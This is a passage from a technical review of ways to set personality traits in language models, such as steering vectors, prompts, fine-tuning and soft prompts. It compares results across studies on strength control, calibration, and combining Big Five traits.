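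Besides the usual vectors, the experiment included a new kind of steering that imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer written under a steering prompt and ran it through the model with and without that prompt. Subtracting the two sets of activations shows what the prompt contributes at each token. They found that the prompt has a large effect at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could turn sycophantic, and hardly any at others. A constant vector can't reproduce this pattern because it is applied at the same strength to every token.

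Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

*h* → *h* + *α* · *λ*(*h*) · *z*

Here *h* is the residual stream at that token, *z* is the steering vector and *α* is the overall coefficient. The function *λ* multiplies *h* by learned weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. For example, *λ* could be 2 at the end of a sentence, where the model is steered strongly, and 0 in the middle of a word, where it isn't steered at all. The researchers trained *z* and *λ* to make the steered activations match those of the prompted model, using only answers in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent.

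The table shows average trait scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is the score at coherence 80, and the second is the score at the prompt's own coherence.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
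| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

The results for token-specific steering at one layer show why methods should be compared at the same coherence. On Llama 3.1 8B, this steering scores 98.8 at coherence 80, apparently ahead of the prompt's 95.7. It scores only 74.7 at the prompt's own coherence, which must have been higher than 80 given the drop in steering's score.

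In a matched comparison, the average-difference vector, which is what most people mean by a steering vector, scores far below the prompt. It trails by more than 60 points on both Llama models and by about 37 on Qwen. The best all-layer methods score at least as high as the prompt. They lead it by about 12 points on Qwen, but on the Llama models token-specific steering leads by only a point or less. Each trait score comes from 200 answers to 20 questions, so a one-point lead is best treated as a tie.

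Steering every layer worked badly in PsySET but well here, probably because Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all the layers together. Training could therefore adjust each vector to the effects of the others. In PsySET, Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated each layer's vector separately and added them all, so the effects could accumulate. Training the vectors requires the developer to generate training answers and run an optimisation for every trait. This loses part of steering's advantage over fine-tuning, although the model's own weights stay unchanged.

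The comparison isn't completely even. The steering methods learned only from the prompt's successes, while the prompt's score includes its failures, and nobody put similar effort into improving the prompt. The coherence rubric also gives full marks only to answers without hallucinations, so a model could lose coherence points for hallucinating even when that is the intended trait.

### The older result from AxBench

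Prompting had already proved hard to beat on a wider range of targets. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each set of tests used 500 concepts, some as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, addressing the user's request and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a fluent essay about the bridge scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe.

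On the tests that steered layer 20, prompting scored 0.73 for the smaller model and 1.08 for the larger one. LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.64 and 0.60, and average-difference vectors scored 0.18 and 0.32. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair to the autoencoders, and that choosing and labelling their features with supervision brings them close to LoRA, which still scored below prompting.

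The all-layer, token-specific method has since scored 0.87 and 1.12, slightly above prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the gain came from expressing the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the total rose even though the average score for addressing the request fell from 1.76 to 1.43, a loss that many users would mind.

### Which rankings hold up

A detailed prompt scores at or near the top in almost every comparison, whether the score comes from a questionnaire, a judge or a style classifier, or the methods are compared at equal coherence. Human judges in Deng and colleagues' study ranked it almost level with NPTI. Prompting loses most clearly on Qwen, to steering methods trained to imitate it.

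The simple average-difference vector does worse than prompting in both AxBench and the equal-coherence tests. The main exception is PsySET's extraversion result, which is less reliable because many prompted answers had already reached the top of the TRAIT scale and the style classifier is often wrong. Extraversion may also be easier to steer with a vector than evil or hallucination. Adding separately calculated vectors to every layer shows little advantage in any of these tests.

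Fine-tuning's rank varies between studies. It had the highest average in Deng and colleagues' comparison, where the training and test questions were both situational, but did poorly in PsySET when trained on statements and tested on situations. Its rank seems to depend at least as much on the training examples as on the method. A fairer test would train on varied conversations, remove any label for the trait and compare the fine-tuned model with prompts and vectors at equal coherence. None of these studies has done that for the Big Five.

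## How finely each method can set the strength of a trait

A designer who wants a slightly anxious assistant needs a method whose strength they can adjust in small steps. Comparing the most anxious assistant each method can produce tells them little about this. Researchers can instead plot a dose-response curve for each method, as pharmacologists do for drugs, by applying it at several strengths and testing how strongly the assistant expresses the trait at each one.

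On a good curve, expression of the trait rises steadily with the dose and covers a wide range on both sides of the model's default, while the text stays readable throughout. The table below uses invented numbers for three imaginary methods. In each cell, the first number is extraversion and the second is coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Smooth method | Narrow method | Fragile method |
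|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 / 88 | 46 / 90 | 35 / 30 |
| −1 | 31 / 90 | 50 / 91 | 22 / 74 |
| 0 | 52 / 92 | 52 / 92 | 52 / 92 |
| +1 | 71 / 90 | 57 / 91 | 84 / 76 |
| +2 | 89 / 87 | 58 / 90 | 61 / 28 |

With the smooth method, each step changes extraversion by 18 to 21 points and the text stays coherent. The narrow method puts the levels in the right order, but they span only 12 points, a difference few users would notice. The rank correlation would be perfect for both methods. The fragile method works for one step in either direction. At +2 the text becomes incoherent, and extraversion drops too because incoherent sentences don't sound extraverted.

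### Adverbs, training steps and coefficients

In PsySET, Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied how strongly they applied each method. In these tests they steered towards emotions such as anger and joy, so the results are only an indirect guide to the Big Five.

The prompts set the strength of an emotion with a word or two, such as "very little". The table shows how often a judge recognised the intended emotion in Llama 3.1 8B's open-ended answers. In both few-shot columns, the prompt is an instruction followed by five example statements. The "pretend" version begins "Pretend that you are a human experiencing very little anger right now", and the "simulate" version asks for "the language and tone of someone feeling very little anger".

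| Strength in the prompt | Instruction only ("pretend") | Few-shot ("pretend") | Few-shot ("simulate") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 59.6% | 76.6% | 24.4% |
| Low | 63.5% | 80.7% | 66.0% |
| No strength given | 73.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| High | 77.7% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Very high | 79.9% | 86.9% | 86.1% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that every level of prompting transfers about the same amount of emotion. With the "pretend" few-shot prompt, going from the weakest wording to the strongest adds only about 10 points. The examples may partly explain this, because a prompt for very little anger still includes statements about clenched jaws and hands curling into fists. Those statements may influence the model more than the adverb that sets the intensity.

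The "simulate" prompt has a much wider range, but almost all of it is covered by the lowest settings. Changing "very little" to "little" adds 42 points, while changing "high" to "very high" adds less than one. A developer could use this prompt to choose between slight and strong anger, but not to make strong anger slightly stronger.

The measure may also make prompts look coarser than they are. The judge picks one emotion label for each answer, so mild irritation and fury both count as anger, and the percentages show how often the emotion was recognisable, not how intense it was. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report separately that adverbs reliably change how strong the tone seems. Serapio-García and colleagues used nine levels of adjectives, and large models' questionnaire scores followed those levels in almost perfect order. Adverbs do have an effect, but their steps are uneven and depend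 on the rest of the sentence. Developers with access to the model's logits can instead use contrastive decoding, which has a numerical setting.

With SFT, the emotion grew stronger more smoothly as the number of training steps increased. Text quality stayed high, at least at the learning rate the researchers chose (the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights). After 1,024 steps at five times that rate, the emotion was recognisable in 85.0% of answers instead of 71.9%, but coherence fell from 4.1 to 2.0 out of 5.

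A developer who sets a trait's strength by the number of training steps has to save a separate adapter for every strength. Rescaling one finished adapter is easier, and in *Persona Cartography* the trait's expression mostly rose steadily with the scaling factor.

The effect of DPO changed unpredictably with more training, and the method consistently made the text worse. In one pair of runs, the intended emotion appeared in 57.8% of answers after 128 training steps and in 49.4% after 256, although a different model judged each run.

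Steering vectors gave the most orderly response, since the emotion became stronger with every increase in the coefficient. They were also the easiest to overdo. Useful coefficients ran from about 1 to 8 when the researchers steered only a few layers, but from about 0.2 to 0.8 when they steered every layer, and even in that lower range steering did some damage to the text.

These ranges shift activations by similar total amounts, although the coefficients are very different. Banayeeanzade and colleagues first scale each vector to a length of 1, so the coefficient is the distance the activation moves at one layer. A coefficient of 5 at two layers adds up to 10. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so 0.55 at every layer adds up to as much as 17.6 if all the vectors point the same way. The ranges apply only to vectors of length 1, so a developer who uses unscaled vectors has to find new ranges.

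Five of the researchers also acted as raters, choosing the answer with more emotion from pairs that the same method had produced at different strengths. For vectors in two layers, the raters saw more emotion at each step as the coefficient rose from 2.0 to 3.5 to 5.0. Perceived emotion rose with strength more consistently for vectors than for the other methods. This check is more useful than the judge's labels for judging intensity, because the raters compared how strong the emotion was rather than whether it was present. However, the raters had designed the experiment, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

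### When a stronger push gives less of the trait

A large enough coefficient can weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. Bas and Novak found this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025; revised in January 2026 as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), a study of 50 behaviours. These included the Big Five, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures such as Marie Curie, formatting habits, and misbehaviour such as deception.

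For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out the opposite or something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions and computed an average-difference vector from the activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

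Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. For most behaviours, the overall trend was downward as the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, so only a small part of the range was useful. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a one-line prompt of the form "You are", followed by a description of the character. These are the average trait scores they give:

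| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Adding a vector can change how a model talks, but playing Marie Curie also requires facts about her life, which the vector doesn't seem to retrieve. If this is right, the Big Five traits are a good target for steering because they are dispositions.

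The 2.9-point lead on personality is hard to interpret because the steered answers were much less relevant and coherent overall. Over all 50 behaviours, their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. Bas and Novak give no separate coherence figure for personality traits, so it is unclear whether the score of 90.8 comes from readable answers. The averages may also include answers produced with coefficients large enough to destroy the text, in which case they understate how well steering works at a well-chosen setting.

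The paper's account of the coefficient tests is also hard to reconcile with its final comparison. Personality traits peak lower than stock characters in the tests but score almost 24 points higher in the comparison. The methods section lists fine-tuning as a third approach, but the paper reports no fine-tuning results.

The inverted U seems to contradict PsySET, where more steering always produced more emotion, but the two studies may have covered different parts of the same curve. PsySET stayed within a working range and filtered out settings that ruined the text, so it may have captured only the rising side. Bas and Novak raised the steering strength to 20 and don't mention scaling their vectors to a length of 1, so their strongest steering could have been far stronger than PsySET's.

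The scoring probably contributed as well. PsySET's judge had to choose a label, and a nearly nonsensical answer can still contain enough swearing to count as angry. That may be why vectors strong enough to wreck the text got PsySET's highest emotion score. Bas and Novak's judge rated how fully an answer showed the trait, so an incoherent answer could score lower.

They also found that the amount of data behind a vector affects how far a developer can raise the coefficient. In the case they show, the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. They suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it. The gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector would steer. Its correlation with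 trait expression across the 50 behaviours was −0.045. A developer therefore has to generate text at several coefficients and score it.

### Turning a trait down as well as up

The methods covered so far mostly strengthen a trait. A designer may also want to weaken one below the model's default, for example to make a chatty assistant reserved. *The Steerable Self* (2026) compares three internal interventions for raising and lowering the Big Five traits in small Llama models.

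Activation addition adds an average-difference vector. Probe steering also adds a vector, but takes it from the weights of a classifier that has learned to tell high-trait activations from low-trait ones. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the trait's direction:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Here *u* is the trait vector scaled to a length of 1. In the earlier example, the vector for anxiety was (1.0, 0.0, −1.0) and the residual stream at some token was (0.3, 1.2, 0.4). Ablation changes the residual stream to (0.35, 1.2, 0.35), which has no component along the anxiety direction. The formula contains no coefficient, so ablation in this form has only one strength. It can remove the model's leaning towards either pole but can't push it past neutral.

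Only activation addition consistently had a larger effect when applied more strongly, both when increasing a trait and when decreasing it. At the best layer, it raised the judge's average score by about 25% (for example, from 60 to 75), which is modest compared with the extremes that prompts reach on questionnaires.

Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* appears to describe the same study, with more detail on the traits. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer either up or down. This is hard to reconcile with her other conclusion, that activation addition reliably controls all five traits in both directions. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that neuron scaling worked especially well on neuroticism, so the difficulty may come from the method or the model rather than the trait.

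The evidence that probes do poorly is mixed. On emotions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that 74.5% of open answers showed the target emotion with vectors from probes, and 74.6% with average-difference vectors. A probe is a classifier, so it needs only the features that best separate its training examples, and these may or may not be the ones that drive what the model writes.

### Giving the setting a meaning

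Even when a trait strengthens smoothly as the coefficient rises, a developer still has to find the coefficient that gives the strength they want. If they want moderate anxiety, a coefficient of 3 may be far too much for one model and barely noticeable in another. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* criticises earlier work for searching over coefficients in such arbitrary units, and proposes units calibrated with a personality questionnaire.

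In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to let a developer request a trait score directly. Their traits were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic, which again leaves out the Big Five. Instead of using a fixed vector, they trained a small network that takes a description of the trait and the current activation and computes which direction to move the activation. A number called the flow time sets how far it moves. They trained the network on answers that showed each trait, without labels for how strongly they showed it.

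Calibration adds the labels afterwards. The researchers ran the model at 13 flow times on ten questions and had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100. They fitted a curve that never goes down, averaging neighbouring points wherever a higher flow time had a lower score. The software uses this curve to find the flow time for a requested score. If the average score was 50 at a flow time of 1.00 and 70 at 1.25, a request for 60 gives a flow time of 1.125.

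For sycophancy targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the calibrated settings gave Qwen3-8B average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on ten new questions. One question was whether modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles. At a target of 20, the model called the matter "a nuanced one", and at 80 it wrote "I couldn't agree with you more".

Across all seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model. This counts only the targets that the calibration curve could reach, which were 22 of 28 for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma had the smallest error, but half its targets were out of reach, partly because the method can only strengthen a trait. It can't, for example, make a model less optimistic than it already is. The targets are averages over many answers, and a single reply can miss by much more.

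Calibration is necessary because the flow time needed for a given trait strength varies between models and can change with further training. A requested sycophancy of 40 needed a flow time of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen's network further, the flow time for a sycophancy of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. A developer who kept the old setting after an update could therefore get a noticeably different character.

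Ordinary average-difference vectors can also be calibrated, without the new network. In a follow-up by Jin and colleagues on Qwen, with three traits and 12 requests, the calibrated vectors could reach 9 of the requests, with an average error of 8.2 points, and kept the text above the coherence threshold in 8. The trained network reached 11, all of them coherent, with an average error of 6.2 points. The network clearly had the wider usable range, but the difference in accuracy is uncertain because the two averages cover different requests.

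In principle, a developer could calibrate prompts in the same way, by scoring the answers at each of nine adjective levels and choosing the level closest to the target. But they couldn't set a value between "a bit talkative" and "very talkative" without finding new words.

### Learning the levels

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026), from the group behind Big5-Scaler, takes a score from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait. Big5-Scaler writes trait scores into a prompt as numbers, but FATE-5 uses a small network to convert the five scores into 64 vectors. These vectors, known as a soft prompt, replace the written prompt at the start of the model's input and don't correspond to any words.

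The method combines features of prompting and training. The model processes a soft prompt much as it does an ordinary one, and its own weights stay frozen while the small network is trained. But the developer needs training data and access to the model's inputs, and nobody can check a soft prompt by reading it. A second stage adds a LoRA adapter, trained with DPO, to make the dialogue sound more natural.

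The small network learns from about 46,000 dialogue examples and two personality questionnaires. Roughly 30,000 of the examples come from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 from Reddit users with known Big Five scores. The Reddit scores are continuous, so the network can learn levels between high and low from them. The researchers calculated the questionnaire answers from the target scores. With extraversion set to 75, for example, the model learns to give 4 out of 5 to a statement such as "I am talkative" and 2 to its opposite.

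Cho and colleagues tested the result on two questionnaires kept out of training. In the table, the first number is the correlation between requested and measured scores when one trait varies. The second is the typical error in points when all five traits take random values. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 28.9 points.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
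| Big5-Scaler prompt | 0.93 / 20.7 | 0.86 / 18.0 | 0.65 / 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 0.45 / 28.8 | 0.74 / 28.6 | 0.78 / 26.8 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 / 10.5 | 0.99 / 8.9 | 0.98 / 12.4 |

FATE-5 comes far closer to the requested scores than the other methods, and the steering vectors do little better than guessing the same score every time. However, only FATE-5 had trained on questionnaires, and one of the test questionnaires, the BFI-2, is a later edition of one used in training, so its items were much like those FATE-5 had already seen. The result shows that a model can learn to report a precise score, but this matters less to users than whether the model behaves accordingly.

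In a test of behaviour, two copies of the model with different random profiles talked for ten turns, and judges picked the one with more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. On Llama, three judge models picked correctly in 75.3% of cases for FATE-5, 77.3% for steering vectors and 63.7% for the Big5-Scaler prompt. But the vectors scored only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 43.0 for FATE-5 and 39.4 for the prompt. This low score suggests the steering was much too strong, and a weaker coefficient might have made the comparison fairer.

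Human raters saw a smaller difference between FATE-5 and prompting. They identified the right speaker 78.7% of the time with FATE-5 and 73.3% with prompting, but rated the prompted dialogues more natural (74.4 against 67.8). The comparison used only ten dialogues per method, though about twenty people rated each dialogue.

The wording of the prompt also accounts for part of FATE-5's advantage. In a separate test on Llama, Cho and colleagues used a prompt that gave each score with a label and a short description, such as "20/100 (very low)" and "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured". The judge models picked correctly 69.0% of the time, which closes almost half the gap. Naturalness was 46.2, slightly above FATE-5's. Without the questionnaire training, FATE-5 fell to 51.3%, close to guessing.

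Picking the more extraverted of two speakers also shows only which one has more of the trait, not how much. A method could pass this test every time and still make a character with a score of 60 sound the same as one with a score of 90. Jin and colleagues measured trait strength directly, but for other traits and in single written replies. Fine control of the Big Five in conversation therefore remains largely untested.

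## Setting several traits at once without disturbing the others

Making an assistant more outgoing may also make it more careless. This is partly because personality traits are correlated in people, and so are the words people use for them. In the pattern psychologists sometimes summarise as the "Big Two", extraversion tends to go with openness, and agreeableness with conscientiousness, while anxious people tend to score lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* checks steered models for the same pattern.

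Models also learn stereotypes. In *PERSONA*, Feng and colleagues computed a vector for each pole of the Big Five and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". They attribute these overlaps to associations in the training text, where calm people are often reliable too.

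### Two vectors at 60 degrees

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with *e* = (1, 0) as the extraversion vector and *o* = (0.5, 0.87) as the openness vector. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding 2*e* moves the activation 2 units in the extraversion direction and 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit in the openness direction. If trait expression followed these distances exactly, the unintended increase in openness would be half as large as the increase in extraversion.

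To prevent this, the designer can subtract the part of *e* that lies along *o*:

*e′* = *e* − 0.5*o* = (0.75, −0.43)

The new vector is perpendicular to *o*, so it leaves openness alone. But it moves the activation only 0.75 units in the extraversion direction, so the designer has to scale it up by a third to get back to 1. The correction costs even more when the designer wants a combination that goes against the overlap:

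| Change in extraversion | Change in openness | Vector to add | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 (unwanted) | *e* | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0 | 1.33*e* − 0.67*o* | 1.15 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.67*e* + 0.67*o* | 1.15 |
| +1 | −1 | 2*e* − 2*o* | 2.00 |

Making an assistant outgoing but conventional requires a steering vector about 1.7 times as long as making it outgoing and curious, and longer vectors are more likely to damage the text. Even making the two trait vectors perpendicular may not make the traits independent, because the model's later layers can mix the two changes.

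### Perpendicular vectors without independent traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They took their vectors from BIG5-CHAT dialogues and reused the layer-selection method from Bhandari's earlier study with Fay. They compared the original vectors with five corrected sets. Two corrections removed only some of the overlap, and the other three made all the vectors perpendicular to one another.

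GPT-4o-mini scored interview-style answers from 1 to 5 with each trait steered up and with it steered down. The table shows the steered-up score minus the steered-down score for Llama with perpendicular vectors. These vectors came from a method that adjusts all five together, so their order doesn't matter.

| Steered trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
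|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.9** | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | **2.9** | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | **3.0** | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | **3.7** | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | **3.3** |

The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. On Llama, each of the five vectors' largest unintended change averaged 3.1 points before the correction, the same as the intended change, and still averaged 2.9 after it. On Ministral, this average fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and the neuroticism vector hardly affected neuroticism with or without the correction.

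The corrections may also have made the text less fluent. In one perpendicular set, fluency for extraversion was 3.8 when steering up and 3.6 when steering down, compared with 4.9 and 4.3 for uncorrected vectors. But the uncorrected figures come from the earlier study, so other differences between the experiments may partly explain the gap.

Another correction, Gram–Schmidt, removes the overlaps one vector at a time. On Llama, steering conscientiousness or extraversion up with the corrected vectors lowered the trait by about 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this reversal to the order in which the method handles the vectors, but standard software for this calculation can also flip a vector's sign, which would be easy to fix.

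The test may exaggerate the interference. Before rounding, the scores in each row are multiples of an eighth, ninth or tenth, which matches the number of questionnaire items about the steered trait. The judge therefore seems to have rated neuroticism, for example, from answers to questions about openness. A warm, lively answer about art could make the model seem calm and friendly even though nobody asked about either trait. Steering towards the low pole also made the text less fluent, and broken sentences can look careless or anxious. But users form impressions in the same way, so a designer can't dismiss the interference as a scoring flaw.

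### PERSONA: adding and subtracting traits

*PERSONA* is more optimistic. It describes the trait vectors as approximately perpendicular, despite the overlaps, and argues that designers can combine them by ordinary arithmetic. To make Qwen2.5-7B sociable and kind, the software adds the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors and applies the sum at one layer. To make the model sociable but less kind, the software subtracts the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one.

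Feng and colleagues tested this by turning questionnaire items into situations, such as how to prepare for a job interview the next morning, and having a judge model score the answers. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" raised extraversion and lowered agreeableness.

They also measured a side effect. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a similarity of 0.60, so making the model nervous should make it somewhat careless too. These are its scores out of 100 with each vector at a coefficient of 1:

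| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

With both vectors, each intended trait was almost as strong as with its own vector alone. The side effects also added up, with carelessness rising by 0.7 points with one vector, 7.7 with the other and 8.4 with both (last row). If side effects generally added up this way, a designer could predict and cancel them.

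However, Feng and colleagues chose "inventive" because its vector overlaps little with the other two. A calm but careless assistant would be a harder test because the vectors for those traits have a similarity of −0.71. If their effects add linearly, both coefficients would need to be 3.5 times as large as for either trait alone.

In another experiment, the researchers held the "outgoing" coefficient at 1 and raised the "compassionate" coefficient from −1 to 2. Extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4. This suggests little interference, but agreeableness moved only 13 points, partly because Qwen was already very compassionate. Selfishness was harder to produce. At a coefficient of 2, the "self-interested" vector raised its trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, which is too little to create a selfish extravert by adding it to the "outgoing" vector.

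*PERSONA* also lets the model choose the mixture. Before each reply, the model reads a description of its character and the situation, then picks a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each trait. The software drops the small coefficients and adds up the rest. In one example, a public defender called Elena has to turn down a team lunch because of a court deadline. The model chose more conscientiousness, less extraversion and slightly less agreeableness. The unsteered reply included "I appreciate the thought", while the steered one included "I'll pass this time".

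Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons. These results don't show how much the vectors contributed. Thinking about the situation first may have helped, and the model could have put its chosen adjustments into a prompt instead of using vectors.

The comparison with other methods covers only one trait at a time. On Deng and colleagues' benchmark, *PERSONA* averaged 9.60 out of 10 on Llama 3 8B, against 9.43 for a description prompt and 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning. The scores for the other methods match Deng and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places, so Feng and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. The 0.17-point lead over the prompt is small enough to come from differences between runs.

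### Sliders: fitting each vector to the earlier ones

Vectors applied at different layers can also interfere with each other. Adding an extraversion vector at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, so a neuroticism vector computed for layer 20 from activations without steering may no longer point in the right direction.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, deal with this by fitting the vectors in sequence. They first train a classifier on BIG5-CHAT text and use its weights as the first vector, as in probe steering. For the second trait, they run the text through the model with the first vector applied at random strengths, then train a second classifier on these activations mixed with unsteered ones. They train the third classifier on activations changed by the first two vectors, and so on.

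The random strengths make the classifier rely less on whatever the earlier vectors change. In the 60-degree example, random pushes along *e* would make the reading along *o* = (0.5, 0.87) an unreliable measure of openness, because it would also vary with extraversion. Those pushes don't change the reading along (0, 1), so the classifier would learn a direction closer to (0, 1). Hoppe and colleagues found that vectors fitted this way overlapped much less than vectors fitted separately.

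For each trait, they chose the layer that best separated the high and low groups, as measured by the squared distance between the groups' averages divided by the sum of their variances. For example, if the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the ratio is 4 / 1 = 4.

In their main test, they tried to give Llama 3 8B high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model. A sharp rise usually means worse writing.

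| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Separately fitted vectors barely changed the personality but nearly tripled perplexity. Fitting them in sequence moved all three traits in the intended direction, although perplexity still rose by 46%, just under the researchers' limit of 50%. Steering at random layers instead of the chosen ones had almost no useful effect.

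This evidence is promising but limited. The researchers repeated the test on Mistral and Qwen models of about the same size, but kept the same target personality. They also asked only for one-sentence self-descriptions of under 15 words, so the results don't show how the model would behave in a conversation. The steered Llama called itself "a total drama queen" when asked whether it worries a lot, and "a total diva" when asked whether it has few artistic interests. The second answer suggests extraversion but hardly answers the question. A plot suggests that openness and conscientiousness changed little, but there is no full table of side effects to compare with the one from Bhandari and colleagues.

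Hoppe and colleagues compared their method with DPO but not with prompting. DPO left the personality almost unchanged. That is surprising, because Li and colleagues' DPO models reached both ends of the questionnaire scale for single traits, so a weak training run may explain the result. Like Baines and colleagues' adapters, the vectors have a limit on their combined strength, so the more traits Hoppe and colleagues steered, the less strongly they could safely steer each one.

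### Which pairs combine and which clash

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. The traits included the Big Five and others such as sarcasm, optimism and impoliteness. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. Traits that started below 70 and gained at least 10 points were "steerable". Three traits were natural and 16 were steerable.

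They then added both vectors in each pair at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5. A pair counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither scored more than 20 points lower than it did with only its own vector. It was dominant if one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell that far.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
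|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Two steerable traits combined well in only 29% of cases, and in 33% both collapsed. This is a problem for characters unlike the usual assistant, such as a rude, sarcastic innkeeper. Combining a steerable trait with one of the model's natural traits is safer, though the steerable trait still faded in many of those pairs. It is not very surprising that natural traits survive, because the model already shows them without steering.

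Some of the clashes may come from too much steering rather than from incompatible traits. Each vector was at the highest strength tested, 2.5, so adding two could move the activations up to twice as far as one. Some pairs that collapsed at that strength might work at 1. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

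### Asking for the whole combination

Researchers can compute a single vector for a combination of traits instead of adding a separate vector for each trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* does this for a different personality scheme. This method doesn't assume that adding single-trait vectors produces the intended combination, but a studio with fifty characters would need to compute a new vector for each combination.

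A prompt can describe a combination of traits in one sentence, but the model may not give them equal weight. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the speaker should be both extraverted and neurotic. The plain prompt produced an answer that mostly showed extraversion, and they present NPTI, their neuron-scaling method, as better at blending the two. This is weak evidence, because researchers choose which answers to print. The prompt might have done better with another question or a fuller description, such as someone who loves parties and worries for days about what they said there.

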